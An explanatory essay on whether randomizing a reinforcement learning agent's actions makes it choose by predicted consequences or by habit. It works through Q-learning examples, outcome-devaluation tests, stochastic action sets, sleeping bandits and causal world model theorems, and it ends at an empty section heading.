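# Does randomizing an agent's actions make it choose by consequences or by habit?

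## What habit and consequence-based choice mean, and four ways to vary actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. In the simplest case, the agent keeps the same actions throughout training, and each action always has the same effect. Designers often remove some of the actions at random, swap what the actions do, add new ones after training, or replace the agent's choice with a random move now and then. They mostly do this to get an agent that copes with more conditions. But it also bears on an older question from psychology, which is whether a learner acts because of what the action will bring about or because the situation has come to trigger the action.

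One view is that an agent whose actions keep changing cannot rely on triggered responses and has to start reasoning from outcomes. Sceptics reply that such training only produces habits that cover more cases. A third view is that changing the agent's goals and costs does far more to make it reason from outcomes than changing its actions does. To judge between these views, we need a definition of habit that applies to software, and we need to know what each kind of training varies and how much of that variation the agent can see.

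### States, rewards and cached values

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes reinforcement learning problems with four terms that apply to rats, people and programs. States are the situations the agent can be in, and actions are what it can do there. Transitions are the moves between states that actions cause, sometimes only with a certain probability. Utilities measure how good or bad things are right now. Machine learning researchers usually say "reward" instead, and attach it to an action in a state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in every state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, which can mean accepting less at the next step.

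*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses an environment with two states. In state 1 the agent can Stay or Go, and both give a reward of 1/2. Stay leaves it in state 1, and Go takes it to state 2. There it can choose Up, which gives a reward of 1, or Down, which gives 0, and both lead back to state 1. (In the original, Up is not always available.) An agent that always chooses Go and then Up gets a total reward of 1.5 every two steps, while one that always chooses Stay gets 1.0. Go is therefore the better choice, even though its immediate reward is the same as Stay's.

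How could an agent learn this without anyone explaining the environment to it? The standard method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. The number, a Q-value, estimates all the reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and chooses well afterwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number below 1. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

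new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far a single experience moves the table entry. The term in square brackets is an estimate, based on the latest step, of what the entry should have been. Because this estimate includes the best score in the next state, information about reward spreads backwards through the table, one state per visit. With γ at 0.9, the scores in the two-state environment settle at the values in the middle column.

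| Action | Score while Up pays 1 | Correct score once Up pays 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay (state 1) | 7.13 | 5.00 |
| Go (state 1) | 7.37 | 4.55 |
| Up (state 2) | 7.63 | 4.50 |
| Down (state 2) | 6.63 | 4.50 |

Such scores are cached values, which the agent stores during training and looks up when it has to choose. In state 1 it compares 7.37 with 7.13 and goes. Those numbers come from consequences the agent met in the past, but the comparison does not involve Up or the reward Up now gives. Dolan and Dayan describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes that they predict". An agent that learned from consequences but does not consult them when it chooses is called model-free.

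If Up's reward is now cut to 0, going earns only 0.5 every two steps, while staying earns 1.0. A model-based agent, or planner, has a world model that records that Go leads to state 2 and what reward each action there gives. Once the planner learns that Up's reward is 0, it changes that one entry, recalculates the total for each route and switches to Stay at once.

The Q-learner keeps choosing Go after the cut. Suppose it always takes the highest-scoring action and has a learning rate of one half. Its first trip after the cut does not lower the score for Go, because the correction to Go uses the stored score for Up, which is still 7.63. The score for Up begins to fall only when the agent takes Up and receives nothing, and the score for Go begins to fall on the next trip. The agent makes three trips before it first tries Stay, and then switches between Go and Stay for a while because all the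 scores have to fall to their new levels.

### Two tests for habit

Consequence-based choice is what Dolan and Dayan call goal-directed behaviour. Learned behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about and if the subject wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is an action triggered by the situation, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) add in *Bad habits–good goals?* that a particular response lies somewhere on a continuum between the two.

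Each half of the definition has its own test. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, describe the usual procedures. In outcome devaluation, an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter lets it eat its fill of one food, then offers the lever and chain together, with neither producing food. If the animal now neglects the action that used to produce the food it is sick of, its choice depended on that food's current value. The experimenter must withhold food during the test because otherwise the animal could learn from the test itself that the action produces food it no longer wants. In contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before but begins to arrive whether or not the animal presses. An animal that keeps track of what its actions cause will then press less.

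Both tests can also be run on software agents. For outcome devaluation in the two-state environment, the experimenter trains an agent and makes an exact copy of it. One of the two then starts in state 2 repeatedly and learns that Up now gives no reward. Each trial ends as soon as it returns to state 1, so it never acts from there. The experimenter then switches off learning in both agents, puts both in state 1 and counts how often each chooses Go. In a Q-learner, the extra phase lowers the score for Up from 7.63 to 6.63, level with Down, but leaves the score for Go at 7.37, above Stay. The Q-learner therefore chooses Go exactly as often as the other agent and fails the test, whereas a planner that recorded the new reward chooses Stay.

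Animal researchers have no equivalent of the twin. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a trained machine, unlike a person, can be copied, so any difference between the machine and its copy must come from the history that only one of them had. Because many agents choose partly at random, the comparison has to be made over repeated trials.

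If an agent's learning is switched off and it isn't told about the devaluation, it will keep choosing Up however it works inside. Even a perfect planner would, because its model still predicts a reward of 1 for Up. The agent must therefore be informed either before the freeze, in a separate phase like the one just described, or through its input, as a display of current rewards or, for a language model, a sentence. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish what a model carries in its weights (the numbers that training sets) from what it carries in its context (the text currently in front of it). Restarting the agent clears the context but not the weights, so an experimenter who announces the devaluation in the context and then restarts the agent has erased the announcement.

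Some agents can also learn with their weights frozen. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks until it can learn a new one from its memory of the last few steps, without any change to its weights. For such an agent, the test should use only the first choice, made before it has visited state 2 and learned about Up from experience.

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome's worth unchanged, but the 1 that Up used to earn now arrives on every second step regardless of what the agent does. Going still yields 1.5 every two steps, but staying now yields 2.0. Again, the agent must learn about the change without practising the actions, for instance by watching the 1 arrive this way for a while before the freeze or by reading the new rule. An agent that chooses by consequences then switches to Stay, while one that acts by habit keeps choosing to go.

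*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind this second test to define agency. It proposes, roughly, that a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions began to have different effects. The timing of that change matters, because a Q-learner also adapts if it can keep learning for long enough, whereas the two tests require behaviour to change before any relearning.

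### Tracking outcomes and predicting them

"Consequence-based" can describe an agent's behaviour, meaning that its choices change when the outcomes change, or its internal process, meaning that it predicts what each action will lead to and chooses by that prediction. The two are easily confused because they go together in a textbook planner. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) warn that very different internal processes may generate similar behaviour. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes the same problem in people, whose actions may arise from goal-directed control, from habit or from both together. It also cites recent accounts that tie habit to sheer repetition rather than equating it with model-free learning.

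An agent can pass the devaluation test without simulating anything step by step. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the successor representation, a method that stores how much of each future state to expect separately from what the states are worth. A version that counts actions fits the two-state example. While the agent alternates between Go and Up, it records that choosing Go means about 5.26 future Go's and 4.74 future Up's, discounted for delay. Multiplying these by their rewards, 1/2 and 1, and adding the results gives 7.37, the same score as before. When Up's reward falls to 0, the agent can redo the multiplication. Go is now worth 2.63, while staying once and then resuming the old routine is worth 2.87. Both numbers are far too low because they are calculated as if the agent will return to its old routine, but staying correctly ranks higher, so the agent stays.

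This agent cannot adjust immediately when the transitions change instead of the rewards. If Stay and Go swap effects, its stored counts become out of date, and only new experience in state 1 can correct them. So the agent keeps choosing Go, which now leaves it where it is, and earns 1.0 every two steps when it could earn 1.5. *Predictive representations* also describes such agents as adjusting quickly to new rewards but not to new transitions. Classic devaluation experiments changed only the value of outcomes, so they cannot distinguish a planner from an agent like this.

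The opposite mismatch also occurs, when an agent predicts outcomes but its behaviour doesn't follow them. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) refines a devaluation-like test for software built by Van Seijen and colleagues. The environment has two exits. At first one gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2, and the agent learns to head for the higher reward from almost everywhere. Then that reward drops from 4 to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that exit, which it cannot leave except by ending the episode. For the evaluation, the experimenters freeze learning and start the agent from places all over the environment. An agent that uses its model well should now head for the other exit, even though it has had no new experience outside the zone.

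Wan and colleagues ran this test on three simple agents, each of which learned a model of the environment. All three did equally well on the original task, but only one adapted. It looked one step ahead and kept updating the stored values of states picked at random from the whole environment. One of the agents that failed updated only the state it was in, so the change in reward never affected the values of states outside the zone. The other predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions were based on how it had behaved before. A model-free agent earned more reward than either agent that failed, because it kept walking to the devalued exit and collecting 1 each time, while they mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two deep learning agents that learn models from images, also adapted poorly, as MuZero had in the earlier study by van Seijen and colleagues. Those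 systems are old now, and their scores are no guide to how current ones would do. But the reason the simple agents failed doesn't depend on their age, since a world model changes behaviour only if the agent uses it when choosing actions.

### Four ways to vary actions

Random availability means that the agent can use only a random subset of its actions at each step or in each episode. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where the same search query comes in twice but one ad is unavailable the second time because the advertiser has run out of budget. In the two-state environment, suppose Up is available with probability p. Going then earns an average of 1/2 + p every two steps, and staying is better when p is below 1/2. An agent that learned its scores with Up always available will go even when p is below 1/2, and will earn less than if it had stayed.

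The agent observes which actions are available before it chooses, and an available action always does what it did before. It isn't given the value of p, but it doesn't need it. Boutilier and colleagues change Q-learning only by taking the highest score in the next state over the actions that turned out to be available there, and the scores come to reflect how often each action is available. They also prove that the best policy is then a fixed ranking of actions in each state, a result that sceptics can rely on heavily.

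With execution noise, the agent chooses freely, but the environment sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one or repeats the previous one. In one of the grid environments that Wan and colleagues used, a quarter of the agent's moves went in a random direction. The agent gets no warning. It may notice afterwards that it has landed somewhere odd, but often it cannot tell whether its own action failed or the environment is simply unpredictable. It can do well without knowing. If a coin toss between the two available actions overrides a quarter of the choices in the two-state environment, an agent that aims for Go and Up earns about 1.35 every two steps, against 1.08 for one that aims for Stay and takes Up when it slips into state 2. These scores average over the noise, and the better choice is the same as without it. Random availability has a similar effect if the designer hides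 which actions are available, so that the agent picks Up and finds that nothing happens.

Relabelling actions changes what the same output does from one episode to the next. For example, an agent might have two buttons in state 1, A and B, with a coin toss at the start of each episode deciding which one means Go. If a light shows the result of the toss, the light is part of the state, and a Q-learner can keep one set of scores for "light on" and another for "light off". It still only looks up scores, though its table can grow very large, since seven buttons allow 5,040 arrangements. If there is no light, the agent has to press a button to find out. If pressing A takes it to state 2, then A means Go for the rest of the episode. To use that, the agent must remember the result of its own action. An agent without memory can't tell which button means Go, because state 1 looks the same either way.

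New actions are ones that did not occur in training. Suppose a third option, Leap, appears in state 2 after training; it gives a reward of 2 and leads back to state 1. Without a description, both the planner and the Q-learner have to try Leap to learn its value, because neither the world model nor the table has an entry for it. With a description, only the planner can work out Leap's value before trying it. It can add "reward 2, returns to state 1" to its model and find that going now yields a reward of 2.5 every two steps.

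A plain table has no row for such a line. But many model-free agents instead compute scores from an action embedding, a list of numbers that represents an action so that similar actions get similar numbers. If Leap's embedding is close to Up's, Leap immediately gets a score close to Up's, and the agent may well choose it the first time it is available. This can look as if the agent had worked out what Leap does, but a decoy that resembles Up just as closely and earns no reward would get much the same score.

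## The case that changing actions forces an agent to reason from outcomes

A habit links a situation to an output, such as a particular button, and the link earns reward only as long as the output keeps doing the same thing. In one version of the two-state environment, state 1 has two buttons, A and B. A coin toss before each episode decides which one means Go and which means Stay, and no light shows the result. The agents compared here always take Up in state 2. In an episode of 20 steps, an agent that always presses A earns 15 if A means Go and 10 if A means Stay, averaging 12.5. Pressing at random earns about 13.2, which is the best an agent without memory can do. An agent that presses A once, notices whether it has moved, and then uses whichever button means Go averages 14.75.

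The button that leads to state 2 changes from episode to episode, but reaching state 2 and choosing Up always earns a reward. Rewards strengthen "press A" in half of the episodes and weaken it in the other half, while every episode rewards getting to state 2. People who think that changing actions makes an agent reason from outcomes expect the agent to learn what stays constant. On their view, it ends up with some record of which outcomes are rewarded and a way to find out which output currently leads to them.

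### When no ranking of Go and Stay works

Random availability can also make a fixed response fail, but only if the action set lasts long enough to matter for planning. In the version Boutilier and colleagues studied, the environment draws a new set at every step. An agent in state 1 can't know whether Up will be available when it gets to state 2, so it can do no better than a fixed ranking of Go and Stay.

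Now suppose the designer draws the set once per episode and shows it to the agent at the start. Stay, Go and Down are always in the set, and Up is in it half the time. Staying earns 1.0 every two steps whether or not Up is in the set. Going earns 1.5 every two steps when Up is in the set but only 0.5 when it is missing, because the agent then has to take Down. So the agent should go if Up is in the set and stay if it isn't. An agent with a fixed ranking makes the same choice in both kinds of episode, because Go and Stay are always available. Whichever it ranks first, it averages 1.0 every two steps, against 1.25 for an agent that checks for Up.

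An episode without Up is a lot like outcome devaluation, since the correct scores for Go and Stay are the same as when Up is available but gives no reward. To do well, the agent has to change what it does in state 1 because of a change in state 2, before it goes there. The devaluation test would still be new to the agent, since in that test Up stays available and only its reward falls.

A Q-learner can handle this by treating the action set as part of the state and keeping separate scores for each set. With one removable action, that takes two groups of scores. With m removable actions, there are up to 2^m sets, and a table may need an answer for each set in every state. Ten actions give 1,024 sets and 20 give 1,048,576. If all the sets are equally likely, an agent with 20 removable actions needs about 15 million episodes on average to see each set once. For the same 20 actions, a world model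 needs only 20 entries per state, one for each action, plus a procedure for comparing routes, and the storage it saves over a table grows with the number of actions.

In the two-state environment, the agent only needs the rule "go if Up is in the set", which is so simple that it hardly counts as reasoning. In a larger environment, one route to a reward might need Unlock and then Climb, while another needs Row and then Dive. To set off in the right direction for every possible set, the agent must somehow have the information that Unlock and Climb belong to one route and Row and Dive to the other. With more and longer routes, that information looks more like a world model. The case for random availability is most convincing in these larger environments, and it depends as much on the environment being complicated as on the actions being random.

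### Changing what an action does as a test of agency

Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency fits this view well, because it depends on whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They want it to exclude things that get good results by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their example of something that does adapt is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left.

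This suggests a test in which the experimenter changes what the action does, makes sure the system can learn of the change (through repeated trials, for instance), and checks whether its policy changes. Kenton and colleagues add a control to find out what the system is adapting for. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up. A mouse that was adapting to get cheese should now stop responding to changes in the ice. If it still switches sides whenever the ice changes, it is reacting to the ice itself. The control assumes that agents don't switch between equally good policies for no reason.

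Training on relabelled actions puts an agent through the first part of this test in every episode. Swapping Go and Stay is like making the ice so slippery that the mouse always lands on the opposite side, and only a policy that responds to the swap earns full reward. Kenton and colleagues say that most trained policies fail the test. A policy stops changing when training ends, so it can't adapt to new effects. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. However, a policy with memory can respond to a relabelling within the episode even though its weights stay fixed. If training on relabelled actions works as hoped, the finished policy can do some of the adapting that previously only the training process could do.

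A fair test would have to use labellings not seen in training, because an agent with a light and a separate table for each labelling also passes on the familiar ones. With seven buttons, a designer could train on 4,000 of the 5,040 arrangements and test on the rest. Relabelling also gives the agent no practice at the control, because where the agent goes affects its reward in every training episode, so it never has a reason to learn that a relabelling can be irrelevant.

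### The 2024 theorem on causal world models

Richens and Everitt, who both worked on that definition, later proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent must have learned a good deal about causes if it adapts well enough to changes in its environment. They consider local interventions, which change the value of one variable regardless of the others' values, for example by fixing, shifting or inverting it. They also allow the intervention to be chosen at random. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

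A causal model lists which variables directly affect which others, and gives the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every lottery over local interventions, its policies determine the full causal model of everything that affects its reward. If the regret is small but not zero, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out weak causal links.

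The proof assumes that an observer can test how the agent acts under different conditions. For example, an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry and earns 1 if it is right. The lawn is dry with probability 0.7 when it doesn't rain and wet with probability 0.9 when it does. (These probabilities come from a worked example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.) The observer doesn't know these probabilities, but can announce any change to the rain or the lawn and see how the agent bets.

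If the observer announces that there will be no rain, the agent bets on dry, which shows only that dry is more likely than wet. To find out how much more likely, the observer announces a lottery. With probability q there will be no rain, and with probability 1 − q someone will soak the lawn with a hose. A bet on dry now wins with probability 0.7q, and a bet on wet wins with probability 0.3q + (1 − q). The two are equal when q is 5/7, so a perfect agent bets on wet below that point and on dry above it. The observer tries many values of q, finds where the agent switches, and calculates the probability that the lawn is dry when there is no rain as 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7.

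For rainy days, the observer combines rain with a lottery in which someone dries the lawn. The switch then comes at 5/9, which means the lawn is wet with probability 0.9 after rain. Without rain the probability is only 0.3, so rain must affect the lawn. The observer can then use what it has learned about the lawn to ask what affects the rain, and continue back along the chain of causes.

The theorem has several assumptions, some of them mild. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, because otherwise one fixed policy would do well everywhere without the agent knowing anything about the environment. The observer must know the payoffs and which variables exist. The result holds for "almost all" tasks, and the exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the reward varies but never its average. The agent is also told what has changed, which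 seems unrealistic. Richens and Everitt reply that coping without being told is harder, and that an agent able to do so could ignore the information if it were given, so the theorem also covers agents that aren't told.

Two other assumptions limit the theorem much more. First, the agent must do well under all these changes to every variable in the environment, which would be hard for any real system. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less complete causal knowledge. They add that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will, since its training data may not contain enough information. Second, the agent's decision must not affect its reward by changing the environment. A bet on whether a lawn is wet meets this assumption because betting doesn't wet the lawn. Choosing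 Go moves the agent to state 2, so the 2024 theorem doesn't cover the two-state environment, or most other reinforcement learning problems.

### Which of these changes come from randomizing actions

In the lawn example, the theorem requires changes to the rain and the lawn, and Richens and Everitt explicitly leave out changes to the agent's decision. Randomizing actions changes the bets. A designer might remove one of the bets on random days (random availability), replace some of the agent's bets with random ones (execution noise), or add a third bet (a new action). None of these supplies the changes that the theorem requires. An agent could cope with a missing bet, for example, by taking the one that is left, without knowing anything about rain.

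Relabelling the buttons comes closer to what the theorem requires. If we count their arrangement as a variable in the environment, like rain, then changing it is one of the required interventions. So is switching off the light that shows the arrangement, because the theorem includes changes that hide some of the agent's inputs. But these changes concern only one variable, so an observer could work out from the agent's responses how often A means Go, and nothing about the rest of the environment. The observer would also have to know from the start what each button does under each arrangement, because that is part of the payoffs.

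Later work extends the theorem to decisions that change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model in these cases too, and apply the result to tasks with many steps. This brings the theorem much closer to reinforcement learning. However, the method in their earlier workshop paper, the source of the lawn probabilities, assumes that the direct effects of the decision under study are already known. If an agent controls a lawn sprinkler, for example, the observer must already know how the sprinkler affects the grass. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a shorter version, likewise recovers everything except the variables that the decision directly affects. Relabelling is supposed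 to teach exactly those direct effects. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does recover the effects of actions from a policy, but by varying the agent's goals.

### Containing a model and consulting it

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show how the agent chooses. Suppose a programmer writes a betting program with two stored numbers. When the announcement is "no rain with probability q, otherwise a soaked lawn", the program bets on dry if q is above 5/7. When it is "rain with probability q, otherwise a dried lawn", the program bets on wet if q is above 5/9. An observer can recover the probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 from these bets, just as they could from the bets of an agent that predicts the state of the lawn each time, even though the program only compares q with a stored number. Richens and Everitt's wording allows for this, since they call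 the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that either can be used to answer the same causal questions.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the term "world model" in the paper's title because an agent doesn't necessarily reason with the model that an observer recovers from its choices. It compares the theorem to a classic result in decision theory. If someone's bets satisfy certain axioms, an observer can construct a utility function that fits them, but the person doesn't necessarily calculate with that function. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer asks about. Questions about sodium intake and blood pressure would produce one causal model of a person's beliefs about health, and questions about dietary habits and life expectancy would produce another, even if the person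 thinks in terms of neither.

I find this objection convincing as a point about the theorem.

The best reply from supporters of the view is that storing every answer can take far more memory than storing the causes and working out the answers from them. Two stored numbers are enough for two announcements, but 20 variables that can each be on or off allow 1,048,576 combinations of fixed values, before counting any lotteries. An internal model therefore becomes more likely as the changes become more varied. But this argument depends on the size of the tables, which the theorem doesn't address, and training may still find a compact rule that is neither a full table nor a model.

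Showing that an agent consults a model requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite work by Li and colleagues (2022) on a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in training. So the network was using the representation, but it recorded the positions of the pieces, which is less than a model of what each move does.

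Researchers could try something similar on an agent trained with relabelled buttons. They would look for where it stores "A means Go" during an episode and change it to "B means Go". If the agent uses that information to reach outcomes, it should start pressing B. If it also learns that Up no longer gives a reward, it should switch to A, which it now takes to mean Stay. An agent that had only learned to repeat whichever button moved it last time would have no reason to make that second switch.

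## The case that changing actions only produces better habits

Sceptics would not expect an agent to make that second switch just because its actions varied in training. Reward depends only on what an agent does, so an agent that looks up the right action gets the same reward as one that works it out. If a stored solution to the randomized task exists and training can find it, varying the actions gives the agent no reason to predict outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues proved that a very small stored solution exists whenever the environment randomly redraws the set of available actions at every step.

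### Why one ranking per state is enough

Boutilier and colleagues start with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning environment, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. They add a random draw of the available actions each time the agent enters a state, and call the result a Markov decision process with stochastic action sets. The odds of drawing each subset of actions may differ between states, and some actions may tend to be unavailable together. But the draw can't depend on anything that happened before the agent reached the state.

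The theorem is that every state has one fixed ranking of all the actions, and an agent that always takes the highest-ranked available action does as well as any agent can.

To see why, suppose state 2 has a third action, Across, which gives a reward of 0.6 and also leads back to state 1. Whether or not Across is available on a given visit, Up gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, where the environment makes a new draw with the same odds. So the value of Up doesn't depend on whether Across is available. The same reasoning applies to every action in every state, so each action has a single value per state. The agent does best by taking the available action with the highest value, and in state 2 the ranking is Up, Across, Down.

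A more elaborate policy can't beat a fixed ranking of the actions. Suppose a policy took Up rather than Across when Down was available, but Across rather than Up when Down was missing. The values of Up and Across don't change between the two visits, so if one is worth more than the other, the policy loses reward when it takes the worse one. If they are worth the same, a fixed ranking does just as well.

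With 20 removable actions, the agent needs only 20 scores in each state, about as many entries as a world model would need. This removes much of the argument that world models save storage.

Q-learning finds these scores with the small change described earlier. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the scores converge to the correct values if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks slowly enough for the scores to move as far as they need to but fast enough for chance fluctuations to die out.

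### How the score for Go absorbs the odds of Up

In the two-state environment with a new draw at each visit to state 2, Go is better than Stay only if Up's probability p is above 1/2. Discounting doesn't change that threshold. With γ at 0.9, state 1 is worth 5.00 to an agent that always stays. State 2 is then worth p + 0.9 × 5.00, or p + 4.5. Go and Stay give the same immediate reward, so Go is better exactly when p + 4.5 is more than 5.00.

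| Action | Score learned with p = 0.9 | Correct score with p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay (state 1) | 6.71 | 5.00 |
| Go (state 1) | 6.89 | 4.73 |
| Up (state 2) | 7.21 | 5.50 |
| Down (state 2) | 6.21 | 4.50 |

With p at 0.9, each trip to state 2 updates the score for Go, using the score for Up (7.21) nine times out of ten and the score for Down (6.21) otherwise. The score for Go settles at a value that reflects this mixture. In state 1, the trained agent chooses Go because its score is 6.89, against 6.71 for the alternative. The averaging took place during training, so the agent does not weigh the risk of finding Up missing when it chooses, though an observer might conclude that it does.

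Now suppose the experimenter switches off learning after training, and p then drops to 0.2. The agent still goes, and earns an average of 0.7 every two steps when it could earn 1.0 by staying.

For a fair comparison, the agent must first have a chance to learn of the change, so the experimenter lets a copy of it learn in state 2 alone, as in the devaluation test. A planner that counts how often Up is available will revise its estimate towards 0.2 and choose Stay the next time it acts in state 1. The Q-learner's four scores will stay the same, however often it finds Up missing. Up still gives 1 when it is available and Down still gives 0, so the scores for both already match what the agent experiences. Only the score for Go depends on how often Up is available, and the agent never takes Go during this phase.

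If the Q-learner can act freely and keep learning, it adapts. With a learning rate of 0.01, it makes about 35 more trips before its score for Go falls below its score for Stay.

A designer could prevent the failure by varying p during training and showing it to the agent. But the agent could then succeed by storing the rule "go if the number shown is above 0.5", much as the betting program in the lawn example stored 5/7.

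Boutilier and colleagues also computed rankings for a harder problem, finding the shortest route between two places on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area. One bridge was open with probability p, and every other road was open half the time. At each junction the traveller could take an open road or incur a fixed penalty for waiting. As the bridge became less reliable, the best policies used more alternative routes and travel times rose gradually. A traveller whose ranking assumed that every road was open did worse. The researchers' algorithm did the planning when it used a model of the roads to calculate the ranking. A traveller following that ranking only needs to look up the junction and take the highest-ranked open road, although to an observer this would look like careful contingency planning.

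The theorem shows only that habits are sufficient here, not that training produces them. A planner would earn the same reward, so we can't tell which kind of agent we have from its reward, but we can from a test like the one that showed the drop from 0.9 to 0.2.

### Slot machines that are sometimes out of use

The same idea appeared earlier, in a simpler form, in problems without states. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among machines whose average payoffs it doesn't know. In the sleeping version, only some machines are available in each round. Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, observe that a gambler who knew the average payoffs would rank the machines by payoff and play the best one available. They remark that people seem to choose this way too, for example when they buy the beer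 they like best among the brands a shop has.

One of their algorithms, follow-the-awake-leader, plays the available machine with the highest average payoff so far. It requires the gambler to see what every available machine would have paid after each round. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that its expected total loss, compared with the best ranking, stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it plays. With three machines that pay 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on average, the limit is about 267. If the gambler sees only the played machine's payoff, a different algorithm does nearly as well, with a loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Both results hold even if an opponent chooses which machines are available.

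In a bandit problem, the agent's choice doesn't affect which situation it will face next, so there is nothing to plan. The agent can handle any pattern of missing machines by using stored averages.

Ranking machines by payoff becomes unreliable when playing a machine affects whether it is available later. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) distinguishes sleeping bandits from blocking bandits, in which a machine becomes unavailable for a fixed time after each play. Suppose machine X pays 1 and then blocks for two rounds, machine Y pays 0.9 and blocks for one, and a third machine always pays nothing. A gambler who prefers X averages 0.63 per round, because both X and Y are blocked every third round. A gambler who prefers Y averages 0.70. This gambler still uses a fixed ranking, but the ranking has to account for how each play affects later rounds. Trial and error could build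 those effects into the ranking, just as it built the odds of Up into the score for Go.

### When the past affects which actions are available

The proof of the ranking theorem assumes that the new draw is independent of history. The proof fails in the earlier example where the environment fixes the set for a whole episode, because Go has one value when Up is in the set and another when it is missing.

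In *Sleeping Reinforcement Learning*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) treat each episode as a different Markov decision process when the agent sees the episode's sets of available actions in advance. Their algorithm keeps what it has learned about the effects of actions and recalculates the best policy for each episode's sets, so it is a planner that benefits from knowing the sets early. When the environment draws a new set at every step, independently of the past, the reward lost while learning eventually grows at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

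In the third and hardest case, the next set of available actions depends on the previous set and on what the agent did. Drago and colleagues construct environments in which each action disappears once the agent has used it. When half of the actions are gone, the odds of a good ending are slightly better if one particular set remains and the agent takes the right next action. With 20 actions there are 184,756 possible sets of ten, and the agent can find the right one only by trying them. Any algorithm therefore loses an amount of reward that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

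A simple ranking no longer works in such environments, but this does not favour planners, because the result covers them as well. These environments assign the odds without any pattern, so a world model has nothing to compress and must learn about the sets one at a time, as a table does. A world model saves storage only when availability depends on the past in some regular way, as with the routes in the previous section that needed particular pairs of actions.

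A lookup table can also solve these harder cases. Treating the set of available actions as part of the state gives an ordinary Markov decision process again, and every finite process of this kind has a best policy that is a fixed table of responses. The sceptics' most general point is therefore that varying the available actions never rules out a lookup table, and can only make the table so large that training is unlikely to fill it in.

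### Whether training finds the stored solution

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for each score. Most modern agents instead use a neural network, in which scores share weights, so correcting one also changes others. A network that takes action embeddings as input could rank an action the agent had never tried. But *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) shows that shared weights can also make Q-learning fail, and that missing actions can cause this failure.

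Their example has a left state and a right state, and the actions Left and Right each lead to the state of the same name. No action ever earns reward, so every score should be 0. The scores share weights, so that Right always has twice the score in the right state that it has in the left state. Suppose these scores start at −10 and −5. The agent then learns repeatedly from one experience, in which it moved from the left state to the right state and found Left unavailable there. Q-learning moves the −5 towards the only score available in the new state, which is −10. Because of the shared weight, this lowers the −10 by twice as much, and the scores fall without limit. If Left had been available there with a score of −4, the −5 would have settled at −4, which is wrong but stable.

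The example is contrived, since agents rarely train on a single experience. Boutilier and colleagues had already used Q-learning with neural networks and random action sets in commercial-scale advertising and recommendation systems. Still, a network won't necessarily learn a good ranking just because one exists.

Chandak and colleagues use policy gradient methods to avoid the problem. These methods adjust the policy's weights directly to raise expected reward. The researchers prove that, under standard conditions, training settles at a point where no small adjustment helps, although a very different policy might still be better. The methods also don't require the odds that an action is available. The trained policy takes the state and the available actions as input and gives each action a probability, without predicting its consequences. So, as sceptics predict, training can produce reliable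 behaviour under random availability without a world model.

### Atari agents that memorized their moves

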